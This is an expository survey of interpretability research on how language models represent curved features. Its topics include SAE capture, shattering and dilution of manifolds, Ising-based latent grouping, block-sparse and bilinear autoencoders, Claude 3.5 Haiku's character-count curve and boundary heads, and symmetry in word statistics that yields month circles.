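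Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains a group of latents that exactly spans the manifold's subspace. For a circle, the proof also requires every pair of decoder vectors in the dictionary to have a cosine similarity below 1/3 in absolute value. Seven latents in a flat ring break this second condition, because neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search for the best latents, so it does not guarantee that a trained SAE will find the solution.

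### The synthetic test and the test on Llama

To see which of the three occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built a dataset with known answers. It contains 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six variants of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each data point is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They rescaled all the manifolds to the same typical size so that large ones didn't dominate the loss.

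They then trained SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they chose as many latents as its subspace has dimensions and measured how much of the manifold's variance those latents alone could reconstruct.

The SAE captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, it scattered each manifold over latents that it also used for other manifolds. With many more, redundant latents were active at every point, causing dilution. The test was fairly easy because the 48 subspaces have only 126 dimensions in total and could have fit into 128 dimensions without superposition, although their random placement made them overlap.

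For the realistic test, Bhalla and colleagues used layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity, on 500 million tokens. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and they analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. To obtain known manifolds, the researchers wrote prompts in which one quantity varied, such as a temperature, a person's age, a year, a colour code or a day of the week.

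They found dilution, with individual latents covering limited, overlapping stretches of a manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more latents, even when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupies. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of temperature, where a latent labelled as being about cold weather is active at one end of the curve and one labelled as being about extreme heat is active at the other. Some year latents responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

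For weekdays, the latents were selective for particular days, but the shape of the region where each was active depended on the SAE's design. One popular design divided the space into wedges by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it along straight lines. When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs directly, the decoder vectors matched only weakly, but the activations on any one manifold matched much better. Different SAEs divide the same circle differently, so the boundaries between latents reflect the SAE more than they reflect Llama.

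### Grouping latents with an Ising model

If the latents of a manifold are scattered through a dictionary, a search has to group them. Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are active on the same tokens. Raw counts are misleading, because a latent that is active on almost every token overlaps with nearly every other latent, and two latents can be active together just because both tend to be active with a third. To separate direct links from indirect ones, the researchers use the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

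They set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active on a token and $s_i = -1$ if it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active in general. The *coupling* $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents once the states of all the others are known, and a coupling of zero means there is no such link. Two latents with a positive coupling tend to be on or off together, while a negative coupling means each tends to be off when the other is on. Switching latent $j$ on multiplies the odds that latent $i$ is on by $e^{4J_{ij}}$, so a coupling of 0.5 raises the odds by a factor of 7.4 and one of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor.

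On a circle, compact capture should produce positive couplings, because the whole group is active together. Shattering should produce negative couplings, because each latent is active when the others are not. Dilution should produce both, positive between neighbours and negative across the circle. Since strong couplings of either sign suggest a shared manifold, Bhalla and colleagues ignore the signs when they form groups. They use a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks to identify sets of latents that are strongly coupled to each other, then keep a group only if PCA shows that its activations vary in just a few dimensions.

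On the synthetic data, this recovered the manifolds well, and the groups were cleanest when about 8 to 16 latents were active. Real models present two difficulties. First, Bhalla and colleagues expect clear communities under capture and shattering but not under dilution, which is the regime they found in Llama. Second, exclusion between rare latents is hard to detect. If two unrelated latents are each active on one token in 2,000, they will both be active on about one token in four million by chance, so finding no overlap in a sample of a million tokens is no evidence that they exclude each other.

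### Why cosine similarity worked in 2024 and failed in 2026

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for deciding which latents belong together:

- the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors
- the probability that one latent is active given that the other is
- the correlation between the strengths of their activations
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents coincide with how often they would by chance
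- the Ising coupling

The comparison used three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and the three most important latents for each, chosen with labelled data. A good measure should give high scores to pairs of latents within a trio and low scores to pairs from different trios. The Ising couplings and the conditional probabilities separated the trios most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

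This test was very small. Nine latents make 36 pairs, only nine of which belong to the same manifold. Its result also contradicts that of Engels and colleagues, who found the calendar circles with cosine similarity but nothing interesting with Jaccard similarity, their measure of co-firing. Several differences between the two studies could account for this.

Whether Jaccard similarity can link a manifold's latents depends partly on how the SAE divided the manifold. GPT-2's single-month latents rarely fire together, so Jaccard similarity could not link them. Under dilution, neighbouring latents often fire together, which makes the measure informative. In the example with 24 latents, two neighbours would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.71.

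The choice of co-firing measure also matters. If one latent fires on Monday, another fires on all seven days of the week, and the days are equally common, the two latents have a Jaccard similarity of only 1/7. But the conditional probability that the general latent fires when the Monday latent does is 1. Under that measure, general latents like the three in GPT-2's largest dictionary could link the single-day latents, even though the single-day latents never fire together.

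Choosing only three latents per manifold also puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. The 2024 search could rely on chains of neighbours, but three latents from a larger ring may not be neighbours. In a flat ring of seven, latents two steps apart have a cosine similarity of −0.22. For their reconstruction tests, Bhalla and colleagues picked latents one at a time, always taking the one that best explained what the previous ones had missed. If they chose the trios the same way, the procedure favoured latents that point in different directions.

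The 2026 comparison shows that latents can share a manifold without having similar decoder vectors, and a search like the one from 2024 would miss such groups. It does not show that cosine similarity is useless for finding circles. Nobody has yet run both kinds of search on the same dictionary, with the calendar latents as a known target.

### What the new search found

Bhalla and colleagues applied the Ising method to one of the Llama dictionaries, which has 32,768 latents with 64 active at a time. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which they already knew about from labelled prompts. They do not name the days of the week among the recovered groups.

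The search also found a manifold that Bhalla and colleagues had not been looking for. A scientific text's position on it reflects how much measurement error or imprecision the text describes. Finds like this justify an unsupervised search, since few people would have thought to write prompts for this feature. However, the evidence is a plot of the manifold's shape and the texts along it. Bhalla and colleagues reported interventions to test whether Llama uses the manifolds for temperature, colours and several other features, but not for this one.

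They are cautious about the method and call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution". Many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the pattern of co-firing. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tried to use correlations and Ising-type couplings to recover manifolds from SAEs trained on vision models, with little success.

### Autoencoders built for curved features

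The alternative is to train a dictionary whose basic units can hold a whole manifold. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced the usual latents with quadratic ones. An ordinary latent computes one weighted sum, so it can only detect how far a vector extends in one direction. A quadratic latent can add up squares:

$$z = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

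If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular and span the plane of a circle, $z$ equals the squared radius at every angle. One such latent can therefore detect the whole circle, and the two weighted sums give the position on it. Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on a small Qwen model and inspected about 50 candidate groups, of which roughly half showed some curved structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

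Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, extended the method to a newer Qwen model. At every layer they tested, latents that combined several directions reconstructed the data better than latents limited to one. Between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, individual latents matched by only 15 to 50 per cent, while the overall subspaces matched by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. They have not yet tested the shapes by intervention.

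Other designs group ordinary decoder vectors into fixed blocks, and the sparsity rule switches whole blocks on or off. All the coordinates within an active block are free to vary, so dividing a circle more finely does not increase sparsity. Dalili and Mahdavi trained autoencoders of this kind on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, the coordinates of a single block predicted which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, with 86 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. Reconstruction was slightly worse with the block design.

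In Mistral 7B, they found that 77 latents in the SAE from the 2024 search responded to month names, compared with 8 blocks in their own autoencoder. The leading block contained the full ring of months in calendar order. Removing that block's subspace from the activation vector lowered the probability of a month name from 86 to 41 per cent where one was expected.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested three block designs on synthetic manifolds. A single block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of a shape's variance, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary SAE. Their tests on real networks used vision models.

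Jerpelea and Ananthram repeated the comparison on 128 synthetic features, half of them straight and half curved. They also tried two ways of grouping an SAE's latents after training, and a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together. The scores are the average share of a feature's variance recovered:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
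| SAE, latents grouped by PCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training helped, but less so when the features were correlated, because features that occur together are easy to mistake for parts of one manifold. The block design did not have this weakness, but it still divided some manifolds between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent on the correlated data. Jerpelea and Ananthram used plain blocks on real vision models, and most features were still spread over several blocks.

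## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The calendar circles have only seven or twelve values, and researchers have explained only part of how models use them. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) followed a curve with about 150 values through most of a task in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task is to predict where a line ends in text with a fixed maximum width.

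Source code, emails and court rulings often have such a maximum. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of token numbers, with no character lengths attached. To predict a newline correctly, it has to keep track of:

1. the number of characters in the current line so far
2. the maximum width, which it must infer from the earlier lines
3. the number of characters remaining, which is the difference between the two
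4. the length of the word that should come next.

In one test prompt, the maximum line length is 50 characters and the last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

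For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues stripped the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### Ten latents and a twisting curve

Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million latents from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. In the first two layers, they found ten latents that respond to the number of characters in the line. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, so two latents are active for most character counts, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

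They then averaged the layer 2 activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The first six principal components of these 150 averages account for 95 per cent of their variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the next three the twist is more complicated. Rebuilding the vectors from the ten latents alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors, so the ten latents tile the curve.

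Several attention heads build the curve together. Each important head in the first layer contributes a nearly straight ray, and the sum of these rays is curved. Roughly, a head estimates how many tokens have passed since the last newline, multiplies by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

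### Why a good linear read-out does not imply a line

A linear probe, here a single weighted sum, predicts the character count after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This shows that the counts come out nearly in order along some direction. It doesn't show that Haiku follows the linear representation hypothesis and stores the count as a strength along one direction, because the vectors can also bend in other directions, which the probe doesn't measure.

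The probe's success is weak evidence that the counts lie along a straight line. If the counts were evenly spaced around a half circle, the best weighted sum of the two coordinates would still predict them with an $R^2$ of $96/\pi^4$, or about 0.986, which is almost the same as the probe's score on Haiku (this calculation is not in the paper).

The other evidence does distinguish a curve from a line. If the 150 averages lay on a line, the first principal component alone would hold all their variance. A weighted sum also can't rise and then fall along a straight line, even after ReLU, so a latent that is most active at 45 characters and fades on both sides needs a curve.

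Even with an $R^2$ of 0.985, the typical error is about five characters if the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues found the same typical error when they trained separate probes to identify the exact count. Haiku represents the count only approximately at this depth, and later layers make it more precise.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguishable despite noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activation vectors to a standard length before most computations, which removes much of that difference. Giving every count its own orthogonal direction would avoid the problem but use 150 dimensions. It would also make 41 as different from 42 as from 140, so a small counting error would produce a completely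 different vector.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Ideally, each count would have a vector similar to those of nearby counts and orthogonal to all the rest. Gurnee and colleagues study this ideal on a circle, which has no ends to complicate the mathematics. With enough dimensions, the vectors can match the ideal exactly. The best match in five dimensions keeps one constant part and two waves, one that completes a single cycle around the circle and one that completes two. If each point should resemble only its closest neighbours, the five dimensions have nearly equal weight, and the similarity of two points separated by an angle Δ is approximately

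$$s(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta)$$

This is 1 when the points coincide and reaches zero at 72 degrees, as desired. But it then falls to −0.25 at 104 degrees, returns to zero at 144 and rises to 0.2 at 180, because two waves are too few to cancel out everywhere beyond the peak. Gurnee and colleagues call these unwanted rises and falls *ringing*. The ripples in the curve have the same cause. The curve goes around twice in one plane while it goes around once in another, so it weaves up and down in a three-dimensional plot.

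Haiku's vectors for nearby character counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the cosine similarity between their vectors becomes negative, then positive again. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, in which each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. Describing Haiku's curve with pure waves captures at most 10 per cent less variance than using the same number of principal components, which capture as much as possible. Part of the gap arises because pure waves cannot reproduce the wider ranges at higher counts.

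Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal. This is true for the ideal pattern of similarities they chose, but they did not derive that pattern from Haiku's training objective.

### Rotating one curve against another

To calculate how much room is left on a line, the model has to compare the current count with the maximum width. The newline tokens represent the widths of the earlier lines on a separate but similar curve. An attention head can make the comparison because it computes a *query* vector from the current token and a *key* vector from each earlier token. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query.

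Gurnee and colleagues found *boundary heads*, whose weights rotate the two curves against each other until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A single circle is enough to show the principle. Suppose each character corresponds to a turn of $w$ degrees, so that a line width $k$ has the angle $wk$. If the head turns the current count $i$ forward by ε characters, the dot product is

$$\cos\big(w(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

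It depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining, and is largest when exactly ε remain. The head can therefore detect the approaching end of a line at any width. Another head, chosen at random from the same layer, did not align the curves this way.

One-dimensional representations would not allow this, because their dot product is the product of two numbers. A count of 45 would score 2,250 against a line width of 50 and 6,750 against a width of 150, so the line with far more room left would get the higher score.

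Ringing adds some smaller false peaks to the dot products. These do little harm because the head converts its scores into attention weights with softmax, which gives disproportionately more weight to the highest score.

A single boundary head is still not precise enough. For example, one produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets ε, so that where one head's output hardly changes, another's changes quickly. Together, their outputs form a curve, mostly in two dimensions, on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

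### Whether the next word fits

The model must then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues took activation vectors from about 90 per cent of the way through Haiku's layers and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token. The two sets of averages lie in almost orthogonal subspaces and are only moderately curved.

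If the representations of the two lengths were perfectly straight, $i$ remaining characters and a next word of $j$ characters would give the vector $iu + jv$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors at right angles. The dot product of this vector with $u - v$ is $i - j$, which is negative exactly when the word is too long. A single weighted sum is enough to decide whether to break the line, so the cases where the word fits and where it does not are *linearly separable*. If both lengths were stored along the same direction, the model could not distinguish three remaining characters and an eight-letter word from eight remaining characters and a three-letter word.

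On real text, the separating plane that Gurnee and colleagues derived from the averages had an AUC of 0.91. Given one position where the line should break and one where it should not, the plane ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because Haiku does not always predict the word that comes next. The researchers also acknowledge that the plane does not explain how Haiku handles words of several tokens.

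### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, they first removed the subspace containing it from the activation vectors at one early layer. This greatly increased the prediction loss where the next token was a newline but had little effect elsewhere.

They then changed Haiku's internal character count for the "aluminum" prompt. In three early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average vector for a different count. They did this at the last two tokens so that their counts stayed consistent. Replacing only the part of the vector in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar replacement later in the model, in the subspace for characters remaining, also changed the prediction.

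These interventions show that the six dimensions encode the count, but any 150 distinct points in that subspace could have produced the same results. The boundary heads are better evidence that the shape matters, since the rotation would not work at every width if the counts were in arbitrary positions.

Some heads that normally look back to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a passage in listings of code changes. As expected from the account of the counting heads, inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a newline. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and strings tended to have larger effects when they drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the previous newline.

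### Latents and manifold as two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. Apart from reconstruction error, the latents' activations and the position on the curve determine each other. A boundary head's computation can likewise be described as rotating a curve, or as a long list of the effects that each count latent has in combination with each width latent.

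Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions correct, but they find the one based on latents needlessly complicated and call the added complexity a "complexity tax". With ten latents for the count and ten for the width, the list for one head would have a hundred entries, all of which follow from one rotation. But researchers can use the simpler description only if they know which quantity the curve represents. They can compute the number of characters in a line at every token, but they can't compute the right value for many other concepts. For the steps in Haiku that involve the meaning of the next word, Gurnee and colleagues had only the latents to work with.

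Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs of different designs divide the same manifold differently, but crosscoders of different sizes divided Haiku's curve into very similar ranges. Unlike a closed circle, the count has a fixed starting point at the beginning of the line, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the similarity. Some splitting still occurred. Three latents all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is more active on wide lines and another is most active near the end of a line.

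The team also used the latents to find the curve. In a footnote, Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried probing and patching (replacing activation vectors with ones from other prompts) without looking at the latents, and "did not make much progress". They had trained probes for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They also didn't expect the line width to be present only at newlines, and they began with one-dimensional probes. They identified the right quantities by studying the latents, although dozens of these latents at first seemed to respond only vaguely to newlines. The team understood their roles only after testing them on text with known line widths.

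### Looking for the curve in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activation vectors, but they have looked for the same curve in models with public weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models. Gemma 2 models predicted 71 to 78 per cent of the newlines correctly, while GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20 per cent. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Pythia-410m reached 64 per cent despite being much smaller than the largest GPT-2, which reached 20 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more.

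For each model, they found the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best, and then applied PCA to the average vectors at that layer:

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
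| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The stronger models have a smooth curve like Haiku's, but it appears in later layers and needs about three dimensions instead of six. The SAEs for Llama and Gemma 2 also contain latents that peak at particular counts, and the directions of these latents reproduce most of the curve. GPT-2, in which Engels and colleagues found circles of days and months, has only a weak version of the counting curve. Gemma 3 models have a low linear probe score in the table but predicted newlines about as well as Pythia-410m or better, so a low score does not show that a model lacks the count.

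These results are correlational, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) tested the curve in Llama 3.1 8B by intervention. When they removed its three main components at layer 5, the model's average error in placing newlines in 150-character lines rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

Todd and colleagues also fitted an idealised helix to the curve, using one probe for the count and two for the angle. Removing those three directions made little difference at widths up to 150, even though the count can be read from them. Llama's curve makes about one turn over 150 characters, which is too little to tell a helix from any other bend. When they extended the range to 300 characters, the curve did not make a second turn in those dimensions, and the share of variance explained by the helix fell from 69 to 18 per cent. The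 count therefore lies on a curve, but there is no sign that the curve repeats as the number circles do.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama to bring its layer 5 vectors closer to the ideal helix, without training it on newline predictions. The average error across all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But training the model to represent the count accurately along a single direction reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9. Most of the improvement seems to come from a more accurate count rather than from the helix itself.

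A smaller experiment suggests that the curve and the ability to predict line breaks develop together. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks and found that a counting curve emerged just as the model's predictions became accurate. Removing the curve's subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

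The rotation mechanism has a close parallel in Llama 3.1 70B. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes three attention heads that track how much of a sentence is left when the model has to write a fixed number of words. The same heads also help the model when a prompt contains several random strings of equal length. The model stores the length of each completed string at the mark that ends it, and the heads compare this length with the current position in the next string. Lengths lie on one curve and positions on another. In two of the heads, the curves line up where the position equals the length, with ringing on either side, while the third head matches earlier positions to longer lengths. This is good evidence that the mechanism is not unique to Haiku, although Gurnee and Ameisen also led the Haiku study and the task was not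 line breaking.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves for bracket depth, code indentation, table position and number size in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They found no orderly curve for number size in any of the models. For bracket depth, one principal component explained more than 90 per cent of the variance, which they count as a replication of Haiku's curve. But a single dominant component suggests that the vectors lie close to a line. In the smaller Gemma model, the vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only the vector for depth 0 differed clearly from the rest.

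Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head "twists" a representation, meaning how far it changes the relative distances between points. They found much more twisting in Qwen than in Gemma for indentation and number size. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged and would score zero, so the score cannot show whether these models use the mechanism found in Haiku.

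## Why months form a circle: regularities in word statistics

Months also form a circle in word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models and cannot do arithmetic. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, and methods such as word2vec learn these vectors only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to a regularity in those counts. How often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the interval between them. After allowing for how common each name is, January appears with February about as often as November appears with December. This is a *translation symmetry*, because moving both months forward by the same amount makes almost no difference.

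### From counts to vectors

Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ in a body of text, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that two nearby words are $i$ and $j$. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between the words as

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

This is zero if the words appear together as often as expected by chance. If they appear together twice that often, it is 0.67, close to the natural logarithm of 2.

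Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products match this table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best vectors come from the table's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the *eigenvalue*. Each eigenvector gives every word one coordinate, which is the word's number in that list times the square root of the eigenvalue. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions uses the 1,000 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

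### Twelve months worked through

If the table covers only the months, and each month has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the rest, January's row is 1, 0.5, nine zeros and 0.5, where the last entry is for December. Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A table with this pattern is a *circulant matrix*, and cosine and sine waves are eigenvectors of any such table.

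To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and give month $m$ the value $\cos(2\pi km/12)$, a wave that completes $k$ cycles in a year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with that value plus half the sum of its neighbours' values:

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi km}{12} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\tfrac{2\pi k(m-1)}{12} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi k(m+1)}{12}\Big] = \Big(1 + \cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{12}\Big)\cos\tfrac{2\pi km}{12}$$

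The identity $\cos(A-B) + \cos(A+B) = 2\cos A\cos B$ implies that the matrix only scales the wave, by a factor of $1 + \cos(2\pi k/12)$, which is the wave's eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue, so most waves come in pairs.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Coordinates | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2 | 30% |
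| 3 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 2 | 3% |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | none |

The wave with zero cycles gives all twelve months the same coordinate, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The largest remaining pair of waves has one cycle. Its two coordinates for month $m$ are $0.56\cos(2\pi m/12)$ and $0.56\sin(2\pi m/12)$, which place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle, in calendar order.

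The next pair of coordinates completes two cycles a year, so January and July share a position in its plane. When one of these coordinates is the third dimension of a plot, the circle rises and falls twice, forming a saddle shaped like a Pringle. Higher pairs add finer ripples, like those in Haiku's curve of character counts.

Symmetry guarantees the waves, but it does not determine which pair has the largest eigenvalue. If the association of 0.5 were between months five apart instead of between neighbours, the pair with five cycles would have the eigenvalue of 1.87, and the main circle would run January, June, November, April and so on. The main circle follows calendar order because neighbouring months appear together most often.

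In real text, the association fades roughly exponentially with the interval. Karkada and colleagues show that, for many closely spaced points, the variance of the pair with $n$ cycles is then proportional to $1/(1 + \pi^2\sigma^2 n^2)$, where σ measures how slowly the association fades. The second pair therefore has at least a quarter of the first pair's variance. As σ increases, this fraction approaches a quarter and the circle becomes flatter.

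### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted how often pairs of the 25,000 most common words appeared up to 16 words apart in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. The table for the months was close to circulant, and the exponential curve fitted it well except for each month's association with itself. This exception matters little because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the waves in the same order.

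The predicted shape matched both the Wikipedia embeddings and the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the principal components were computed without it. In Gemma, "May" was out of place at every layer when the prompt was just the name of the month. With the longer prompt, the distortion faded over successive layers. A language model can therefore use context to correct the circle, which a theory of fixed word vectors does not explain.

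The theory also covers sequences that do not wrap around. For the years from 1700 to 2020, it predicts an open curve made of waves with fractional numbers of cycles. The embeddings followed this curve, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others, and this break in the symmetry distorts the curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components varied gradually across the map, as expected if how often two states appear together depends on the distance between them.

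These tests do not cover the days of the week. The theory also predicts the relative sizes of the waves much better than their absolute sizes, partly because the real table has many negative eigenvalues, while the simple version assumes there are none. The theorems are about word embeddings, and the same shapes have been observed in a transformer but not derived for one. Their appearance there is plausible, since other work has found that language models learn simple statistics such as pair counts before more complicated ones.

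### Removing the months' own counts

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the association between every pair of months to zero in their table of word statistics, as if months appeared together only by chance. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but they did not edit the text itself. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the whole vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the associations that the edit had removed.

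The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" the other way round. December and January can therefore end up with similar vectors because they keep similar company, even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a *latent variable*, the time of year, which affects many words at once. (This is the statistician's term for an unobserved quantity and has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE.) Each seasonal word $i$ has a peak date $t_i$, and its probability at date $t$ is

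$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

where $g$ is positive near the peak, negative far from it and zero on average. If the date is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

Here $K$ depends only on the gap between the two peaks. Translation symmetry now follows from the model instead of being assumed, and it applies to "ski" and "beach" as well as to the months.

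This explains why the edit had so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only the 144 entries for pairs of months. With enough seasonal words, the main waves barely change. The limited number of dimensions also reduces the edit's effect. In the idealised theory, an embedding with a dimension for every word would reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros, but one with fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, which include the season.

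Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. When the added words came from the 100 most seasonal words, the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of words added, faster than with random words. The researchers had identified the seasonal words by comparing their vectors with those of the months, so this shows that such words are sufficient, but not that they could be identified without knowing the calendar.

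### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from calendar shifts to any finite group of symmetry operations, and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. In each case the coordinates come from the group's *irreducible representations*, its simplest building blocks. For the cyclic shifts of twelve months, these are the waves in the table above.

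The first repeat of the test on months used a much smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average association at each interval predicted the associations of individual pairs with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The month vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their predicted positions, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

The second case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The symmetries are transposition, which moves every chord by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor. A table with exactly these symmetries has only 19 free values instead of 300, yet it fitted the real table with an $R^2$ of 0.82. The main plane of the resulting embedding is the circle of fifths, the standard diagram of which keys are closely related, and the chords had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with their predicted positions. This is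 the five-cycle case from the calendar example, with chords a fifth apart next to each other on the main circle and chords a semitone apart far from each other.

The third case is a sphere of 188 stars and constellations that other researchers had found in language models. If how often two objects appear together depends on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts a sphere plus finer patterns equivalent to the ripples. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the predicted order in five of the seven models.

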